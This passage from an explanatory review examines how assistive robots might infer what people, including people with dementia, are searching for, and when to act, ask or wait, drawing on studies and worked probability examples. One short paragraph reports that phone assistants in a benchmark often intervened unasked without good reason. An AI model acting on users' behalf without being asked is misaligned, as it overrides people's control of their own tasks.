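The 94 per cent figure shows that the robot was good at finding people who moved atypically, but they may not have been lost. Kanda also counts people who are deciding where to go next as atypical, and does not say how many of the 150 needed directions. One satisfied visitor had only learned that the building had an outlet store. The interviews covered only people who had received directions, so they cannot show how people who declined felt about being approached.

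This method suits a shopping centre better than a home kitchen. Thousands of people walk the same routes through a shopping centre, so the model has plenty of typical behaviour to learn from, and nearly everyone there has a destination. Only two or three people share a kitchen, and the same person may use it differently on a Sunday.

### Why rare needs cause many false alarms

People at home spend little of the day searching or struggling, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones.

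Suppose that 2 per cent of the episodes a robot observes are searches. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the searches and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everything else. Out of 1,000 episodes, 20 are searches, and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 116 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent. In general:

P(search | alarm) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

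Here r is the share of episodes that are searches, d is the share of searches that the detector catches, and f is the share of other episodes that it wrongly flags as searches. The table gives the percentage of alarms that are correct when the detector catches 90 per cent of searches.

| Episodes that are searches | If it wrongly flags 10% of the rest | If it wrongly flags 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
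| 2% | 16% | 65% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this detector. It classifies 900 of the 1,000 episodes correctly, but a robot that never raised an alarm would get 980 right. With the values used earlier for the benefit of help and the inconvenience of a question, asking becomes worthwhile at a probability of 20 per cent. The probability here is 16 per cent, so the robot should keep watching for another cue instead of asking.

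A second cue can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also appears in 90 per cent of searches and 10 per cent of other episodes. Requiring both cues leaves about 16 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 62 per cent of alarms are correct. However, the robot misses four of the 20 searches instead of two.

But one activity often produces several misleading cues. A person tidying up, for example, opens many drawers and also returns to them. If half of the original false alarms also show the second cue, only 25 per cent of the remaining alarms are right. A different kind of cue, such as an unopened parcel on the table, therefore helps the robot more than another measurement of the same movements.

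The same arithmetic applies to the Osaka results. If the classifier had caught 91 per cent of atypical shoppers and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of ordinary ones, about 60 per cent of all visitors would have had to move atypically for 94 per cent of the robot's approaches to be right. More likely, the robot wrongly flagged a smaller share of ordinary shoppers, or approached only the clearest cases.

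### Rummaging in dementia

Some people with dementia go through cupboards, drawers and the fridge without an obvious reason, a behaviour known as rummaging. To a robot, this would look just like a search. The National Institute on Aging's *When a Person with Alzheimer's Rummages and Hides Things* (2017) advises carers that the person may be looking for something specific but be unable to say what it is, or may be hungry or bored.

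The robot needs different observations to test each of these explanations. A hungry person will probably stop when they find something to eat, and the time since their last meal is a useful clue. A bored person may be content to keep handling one thing after another. Someone looking for a particular object they cannot name may reject everything the robot holds up but still recognise the right object when they see it.

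Some of these searches are for objects that really are missing. In *The experiences of family caregivers in response to a dementia diagnosis disclosure*, one carer describes a man who looked for things every day and often lost money and necklaces. People with dementia may also hide things themselves. The Alzheimer's Society's *Dementia and hiding, hoarding or losing things* explains that they may then think someone is taking their belongings. A robot that had seen where the necklace went could help without having to infer much.

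Other activity has no target object. In *Disruption, control and coping*, a study of people with dementia in hospital, a woman called Amy describes how her father, who was calm during his stay, collected other patients' belongings at night. A goal-inference program would look for one object that explained his route from bed to bed, but he may have wanted only to collect things. The researchers regarded the collecting as purposeful, although it disturbed the other patients.

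### Reasons for wandering

About 60 per cent of people with dementia who live in care homes wander at some point, according to Mikhaylova-O'Connell, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) in *There is always a reason why someone is doing something*. They use "wandering" to mean frequent, persistent walking that staff or relatives may find difficult to support. Clinicians disagree on the definition. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Wandering/Aberrant Motor Behaviour in Patients with Dementia* defines wandering as a pointless pursuit in a state of disorientation, but adds that some studies have found a purpose in it. Another definition is movement whose purpose other people may not understand, which leaves open whether the problem lies with the walker or the observer.

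The term also covers very different behaviours. *An approach to and the rationale for the pharmacological management of behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* lists, among others, walking at night, repeatedly trying to leave the house, and pottering about while trying and failing to wash up or weed the garden. It also includes "checking", in which a person repeatedly seeks out their carer. Checking is a search for a person, so a robot that chooses from a list of household objects could never identify the target.

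Mikhaylova-O'Connell and colleagues interviewed 19 care home staff in the north of England. The staff said residents walked for reasons including exercise, boredom, anxiety, hunger, needing the toilet and wanting to see a familiar face. Residents often could not explain why they were walking, and some became frustrated because they could not make themselves understood. One staff member described a resident trying to pick a book off the lift door. Although there was no book there, the attempt showed what the resident wanted, and the staff member's answer was to take the resident to where the books were.

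People sometimes walk without a destination. *Wandering as a Sociomaterial Practice* describes a man in his late eighties with mild cognitive impairment who spent long periods out of the house and could not say where he had been. His wife asked for a GPS tracker. When a researcher walked with him through the garden, he talked in detail about the plants and about how people in Jamaica, where he grew up, cook sweetcorn. The study concludes that for people like him, the experience of walking mattered more than where they went. Inverse planning could represent this only if its list of goals included the walk itself.

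However, people with dementia sometimes do have a destination. *Persons with dementia missing in the community* cites some evidence that people leave their homes or care homes on purpose. It also notes that many people who wander do not get lost, and that some who get lost had not been wandering.

### Why typical behaviour is a poor guide

A system like the one in Osaka treats departures from the usual pattern as a sign of need. In a care home, it might flag the same few residents all day. Mikhaylova-O'Connell and colleagues report that one woman sometimes walked up and down the corridors for four or five hours. Staff tried to get her to sit down, until her husband told them to let her walk, saying she would sit down when she was tired.

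Inverse planning usually assumes that people remember what they are looking for and where they have already looked. But someone with dementia who returns to the first drawer for the fifth time may not remember the earlier visits. The model might then wrongly attribute the return to a high overlooking rate or to a strong belief that the object is in there.

Knowing the person can correct many of these errors. Staff connected early rising with a former job as a milkman or window cleaner, and one resident's constant walking with years of fell walking and line dancing. They also looked for a physical or mental health problem when a resident's habits changed, for example when someone who usually walked stopped, or someone who rarely walked tried to walk more often.

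In Bayesian terms, the robot needs a separate prior for each resident. Suppose one resident walks along the corridor 40 times a day, twice because she needs the toilet, and another walks along it twice a day, once for that reason. When the robot sees one of these walks, the chance that the resident needs the toilet is 5 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second, so a model of the average resident would be wrong for both.

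Such estimates are difficult to check, however. The interviews with care home staff provide the staff's interpretations, not the residents' own reasons. Mikhaylova-O'Connell and colleagues cite another study in which people with dementia gave enjoyment, purpose, lifelong habits and company as their reasons for walking, which suggests that staff and residents see the matter somewhat differently. In *Meaning in Life for Patients With Severe Dementia*, a professional compares interpreting patients' behaviour to a treasure hunt. If experienced carers are unsure, their labels will be an uncertain basis for training a robot.

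### When people ignore a robot's prompts

A robot that cannot tell what someone wants can offer a prompt and observe the reaction. Researchers have tried this with people with dementia, mostly in tasks where the goal was already known. Bradley, Shanker and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, review studies of robots that prompted people through making tea or washing their hands. A human operator controlled the robots and watched throughout, so these studies do not show that a robot could recognise on its own when someone was stuck. People with dementia who tried one of the robots were open to the idea of such help but did not want a robot, although several of their carers did.

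Rudzicz and colleagues tested a mobile robot called ED with ten people who had dementia. The robot watched them carry out tasks and gave spoken prompts. Confused participants ignored it in about 40 per cent of cases, according to *Conversational System as Assistant Tool in Reminiscence Therapy for People with Early-Stage of Alzheimer's* (Morales-de-Jesús, Gómez-Adorno and colleagues, 2021).

A robot may not be able to resolve ambiguity by asking, because silence can have several causes. Someone who doesn't answer "Are you looking for the kettle?" may not want the kettle, but they may also not have heard the question, understood it, or realised that the robot was talking to them. If confused people are the most likely to stay silent, a robot that took silence for "no" would stop offering help to those who need it most.

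People without dementia may also say nothing to a robot. When Kanda's group first offered an information service in the shopping centre, many visitors approached the robot but stayed silent because they didn't know what it could do. The robot gave information to only 54 per cent of visitors. After it began introducing itself and asking narrower questions, such as where the visitor wanted to go, 84.5 per cent asked it something. Shorter, more concrete questions might also help people with dementia, though the shoppers' results cannot establish that.

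Speech can provide another cue. Morales-de-Jesús and colleagues describe a program by Chinaei and colleagues that recognised confusion in conversations with 82 per cent accuracy, using vocabulary, sentence structure and the sound of the voice. Such a program could help a robot tell a confused answer from a refusal, but only if the person speaks.

A person may also try to ask for help without the robot noticing. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India* (Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), 11 people with mild to moderate dementia talked to three devices. One was a small robot that listened only after hearing its name. Participants often forgot the name and just asked their question, so the robot did not respond. All of them could hold a conversation in English, and people with more severe dementia would probably have even more trouble with the name.

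## What wrong, early or late help costs

The longer a robot watches someone search, the better it can guess what they want, but the less searching it can save them. How much evidence the robot needs before it acts therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be as well as how good its guess is.

Suppose a person would find the scissors without help after 90 seconds, and the robot needs 20 seconds to bring them. The table uses invented probabilities to show how much time the robot saves on average, depending on when it sets off. The last two columns assume that bringing the wrong object delays the person by 30 or 60 seconds.

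| Robot sets off after | Chance that it is right | Time saved if right | Average saving (wrong object costs 30 s) | Average saving (wrong object costs 60 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 40% | 60 s | 6 s | −12 s |
| 20 s | 60% | 50 s | 18 s | 6 s |
| 40 s | 75% | 30 s | 15 s | 7.5 s |
| 65 s | 90% | 5 s | 1.5 s | −1.5 s |

With the lower penalty for wrong help, the best of these times to step in is after 20 seconds, even though the robot is still wrong two times in five. With the higher penalty, it should watch for 40 seconds. By 65 seconds its guess is very good but almost useless, because the person has nearly finished. Xie and colleagues' system could observe for 40 seconds and still be useful because people searching alone in their mock apartment took more than three minutes, but many kitchen searches would be over within 40 seconds.

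### Acts that help under several goals

A robot can start earlier if it does something useful whichever goal is right. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper that works this way in simulated flats. A planning program controlled a simulated person who set a table, filled the dishwasher, stocked the fridge, prepared a meal or got snacks. The helper had to work out which objects the person wanted, how many, and where. There were 661 possible goals.

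A neural network proposes 20 goals that fit what has changed in the flat so far. The helper tests these goals by inverse planning. For each one, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps, and the helper discards the goal if the person does something outside that plan. The network proposes 20 new goals when none are left or the 15 steps are over.

The helper then scores every small result it could bring about, such as a plate on the table. In simplified notation, the value of a result e is:

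V(e) = w₁ × p(e) × max(T_person − T_robot, 0) − w₂ × T_robot − w₃ × M

Here p(e) is the share of candidate goals that involve this result, either at the end or along the way. T_person and T_robot are the numbers of steps the person and the robot would need to achieve it. M measures how much further the result would take the flat from its original arrangement, and the three weights w set how much each part counts.

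Suppose 18 of the 20 candidate goals involve a plate and 8 involve a wine glass. The robot needs four steps to fetch either, while the person would get to the plate in 12 steps and the glass in 20. With the first two weights at 1, as in the experiments, and M the same for both, the plate scores 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 and the glass 0.4 × 16 − 4 = 2.4. The robot fetches the plate, even though a correct guess about the glass would save more time.

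The same reasoning can change how the robot helps. In one example, the helper knows that the person needs two plates but not which table they are for, so it hands over the plates and lets the person choose the table.

In 100 test tasks in two unfamiliar flats, this helper sped the person up more than any alternative except a helper that knew the goal from the start, which gave an average speed-up of 129 per cent. As with MindZero, acting only on the single most likely goal worked less well, especially when the neural network had less training. Choosing whatever was useful for the largest number of randomly drawn goals also worked less well, which shows that hedging across possible goals does not make up for failing to watch the person.

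Puig and colleagues then had ten people control the simulated person in 40 trials. The methods ranked in the same order as when the planning program controlled the person, and the speed-up from the team's helper did not differ significantly. But each method had only ten trials, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

When the helper guesses wrong, it can put things back. In one case it picked up a fork, then returned it to its original place because the table already had enough. A version that never returned objects made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the flat and was slightly less helpful. But the person and the helper could both see where everything was, so neither had to search for a misplaced fork. In a real kitchen, the person might look in the drawer for the fork while the robot was still holding it.

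Moving closer commits the robot to even less. *Where Can I Help?* (Bruckschen, Bungert and colleagues) tested a robot that predicted the next four objects a person would use and waited near the places where help was likely. In simulation, it could reach the person in 0.63 seconds on average when help was due, which was not significantly different from the time for a robot that followed the person everywhere. It travelled 84 metres, compared with 144 for the following robot, and stayed an average of 20 metres from the person, compared with 3. Twenty students who watched the robots in virtual reality found this behaviour more pleasant than the alternatives. The study tested only where the robot should stand, and the robot did not provide any help.

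### The argument for learning routines

Patel and Chernova (2026) argue in *Robots That Take Initiative* that robots that infer a goal from current behaviour often do so too late. They can help only with a task the person has already begun, and in a home with many possible goals, the person may finish before the robot can tell which goal they have. These robots also ignore habits. Someone who has coffee at eight every morning gives no cue at ten to eight, but a robot that had learned the routine could have the cup ready.

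Some needs may never show in a person's behaviour. *Two ways to make your robot proactive* (2022) gives the example of advising someone to take an umbrella because rain is forecast. A robot could also use a person's routines to prevent some searches. If someone opens parcels at the kitchen table every morning, the robot could put the scissors there beforehand.

These systems learn from records of when a person moves each object, then try to move objects before the person does. Researchers have usually tested them by comparing their predictions with recorded days, but the person in a recording cannot react to what the robot does. If the robot leaves a bowl on the counter and the person wanted it on the table, the recording continues as if the bowl were still in the cupboard.

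Patel and Chernova therefore ran a closed-loop evaluation with three simulated households. A language model, GPT-4o mini, decided how the person would respond to an unexpected move: leave the object there, put it back, or take it to where they needed it. The researchers used two main measures, both as percentages of the moves the person would have made without a robot:

- Net actions saved are the moves the robot made unnecessary, minus the extra moves the person made to undo its mistakes.
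- Disturbed actions are moves the person still had to make, but from the wrong place, because the robot had put the object there.

For example, if a task would take a person 100 moves, and the robot makes 30 of them correctly but also makes 12 moves that the person has to reverse, the net saving is 18 per cent.

### When the simulated person could react

Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, did well against recorded behaviour, with F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a robot makes the moves a person needs and few others. Once the simulated person could react, the scores fell to 0.216 and 0.002. The table shows how this affected the person's workload. The "scripted person" is a simpler simulation that collects each object from wherever the robot left it and never puts anything back.

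| Method | Net actions saved, reacting person | Actions disturbed, reacting person | Net actions saved, scripted person | Actions disturbed, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Patel and Chernova's method | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Robot that knows the future | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

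With STREAK, the reacting person made about 160 extra moves for every 100 they would have made alone, even though the researchers limited the robot to two moves at a time. The plain language model, which predicted the next moves from up to two weeks of past activity, did even worse.

Mistakes lead to further mistakes because each misplaced object creates an arrangement the system has not seen before. Patel and Chernova describe this with a simple model in which every error makes the next one more likely. A robot that starts out wrong 10 per cent of the time, and becomes one percentage point less accurate with each error, would be wrong every time after 90 errors. The model is pessimistic because it leaves out learning from mistakes, but a test against recorded days would miss the problem entirely.

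The size of the collapse depends on how the simulated person behaves. STREAK and the plain language model each saved the scripted person about 20 per cent of their moves. A real person might put up with a bowl on the counter or switch the robot off on the second day, which neither simulated person could do. Patel and Chernova say studies with real users should check their simulation.

Their own method first has a language model sort past moves into goals, such as a cereal breakfast, then learns the usual order and timing of the moves for each goal. It tracks the current goal from what the person has done that day and predicts the next one. It also learns how early the person accepts help, and waits before repeating a move the person has just rejected.

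The robot saved 17.7 per cent of the moves, about two fifths of what a robot with perfect knowledge of the future saved. Even that robot saved less than half of the moves, because it acted only one step ahead and people often moved several objects in one step.

With the reacting person, 62 per cent of the method's moves for the current goal were right, compared with 53 per cent of those for future goals. Only about a quarter of its moves were for future goals. So although the system was designed to go beyond current behaviour, most of the help it gave, and the more reliable part, came from reading that behaviour. Learned routines seem most useful as priors that the robot revises as the person acts.

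In about one move in nine, the object started somewhere the person had not left it. Patel and Chernova note that the person may have to search for a bowl that the robot shelved in the wrong place. The robot might then see someone opening cupboards and offer to help with a search it had caused. It should check what it has recently moved before considering any other target object.

Some software assistants also err more often by acting when they should not than by failing to act. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested phone assistants that had to decide from a user's past habits whether to act unasked. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, intervened without good reason in 60 per cent of its failures and wrongly did nothing in 20 per cent.

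### When people want a robot to step in

Experiments with people suggest that help can also come later than they would like. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016), 18 people aged 18 to 35 arranged objects on a tray with a two-armed robot. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One helped when the person asked, "Robot, can you help me?", one when the person seemed delayed or in difficulty, and one whenever it could help without getting in the way.

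Thirteen people preferred the robot that helped whenever it could, four preferred asking for help, and one preferred the robot that waited for signs of difficulty. Fourteen liked the waiting robot least, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". Asking for help took longer than working with the robot that helped whenever it could, but people rated the quality of the two interactions about equally.

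The least popular version of the robot was the one that watched for failed attempts. However, all three versions were given the task from the start, so their help was almost never wrong. One object was also out of the person's reach, so the person always needed the robot at some point and had to wait for it to detect this. The experiment therefore shows that people dislike waiting for help when the robot has already been given their goal, but not whether they would welcome a robot that acts on a guess.

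One participant reported moving more slowly than usual to give the waiting robot time to help. A robot that treats slowness as a sign of difficulty could misread this. People adapt to a helper, so the cues a robot learned from recordings of people on their own may mean something different when the robot is present.

According to *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, Peng and colleagues found that users of a robotic shopping assistant preferred medium initiative to high or low. The right level probably depends on the task, as the title of *Preferred Interaction Styles for Human-Robot Collaboration Vary Over Tasks* (2018) suggests.

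### How unwanted help affects people

Even useful help can make people feel less capable. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 working adults to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that the help came without their asking. Unrequested help threatened people's view of themselves as competent and independent more than requested help did. That threat made them less willing to accept the help or use the assistant again, and they expected it to be less useful.

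A second experiment, with 571 people, tested offering help separately from providing it without asking. Both were more threatening than help on request, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Even a question such as "Shall I find your glasses?" may therefore imply that the person cannot manage. The rule for acting, asking or waiting should count this risk against asking.

Harari and Amir's participants imagined a task on which others would judge them, whereas few people take pride in being able to find scissors. But an offer to find someone's glasses could hurt more than an offer to improve their slides if they are worried about their memory. This is a guess, because Harari and Amir did not study robots or older people.

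In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people aged 70 to 90, showing them videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a robotic cart. The participants welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full and with routines such as taking medicine, but otherwise generally wanted to ask for it. Two of the four wanted the system to speak up first when helping them find things. Participants often wanted it to check with them before closing a drawer or moving, since a sudden movement could startle or hurt them.

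Four people are too few to represent older adults in general, but other studies also found a strong wish for control. Participants in *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) insisted that the user have the final say, and a 69-year-old man wanted the robot to stop immediately when told and then ask what to do next. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), which explored a robotic wall, people liked the idea of unprompted help, but some preferred manual control because they feared the wall would misread them.

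In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups, including residents and relatives, agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care. Everyone except the residents thought a robot should first try to persuade a resident who refused therapy. They found it harder to decide when safety was at stake.

A robot that waits to be asked might miss fewer needs than a human helper who does the same. Some participants in *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) thought they would ask a robot for help sooner and more often than they would ask a person.

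### A misplaced mug and missing medicine

If a robot wrongly concludes that a person is looking for a mug, its offer of help may briefly irritate them. If it fails to notice that they need one, they search a little longer or use a different mug. With medicine, a missed need could mean a missed dose. A false alarm does little harm if the robot only asks a question, but if it hands over tablets when the person has already taken their dose, they might take a second one.

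Applying the rule for acting, asking or waiting shows how much this changes the robot's decision. The values below are invented because none of these studies measured the harm.

| | Misplaced mug | Missing medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of right help | 4 | 100 |
| Loss from wrong help | 3 | 100 |
| Cost of a question | 2 | 2 |
| Robot should wait | below 43% | below 2% |
| Robot should ask | never | 2% to 98% |
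| Robot should act without asking | above 43% | above 98% |

A question about the mug is nearly as annoying as a mistake, so the robot should either bring the mug or leave the person alone. For the medicine, it should ask even if it only slightly suspects the person is looking for it, and almost never hand anything over without asking. A single confidence threshold would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two.

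However, if the robot asked each time the probability reached the 2 per cent threshold, 49 out of 50 questions would be unnecessary, and the person might stop listening before the one that mattered. If this raised the true harm of a question from 2 to 10, the robot should ask only above 10 per cent. It would do better to gather better evidence, for instance by checking when the next dose is due and whether anyone has opened the box. A record of doses and box openings also helps when someone with memory problems sincerely gives the wrong answer.

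How long help stays useful also differs. Help with the mug is useless once the person has taken another one, perhaps after 20 seconds. Someone who gives up looking for their medicine still needs it, so the robot can often take several minutes to gather evidence, and it should not stop trying to help when the person stops searching.

Tidying up can also do harm. Lee, Seo and colleagues interviewed one person who kept empty snack items in view to confirm that they had taken their medicine. A robot that cleared these away as rubbish would remove the person's only record. Another participant missed doses when busy with something else. Someone who forgets a dose doesn't search for the medicine, so the robot must rely on knowing when it is due.
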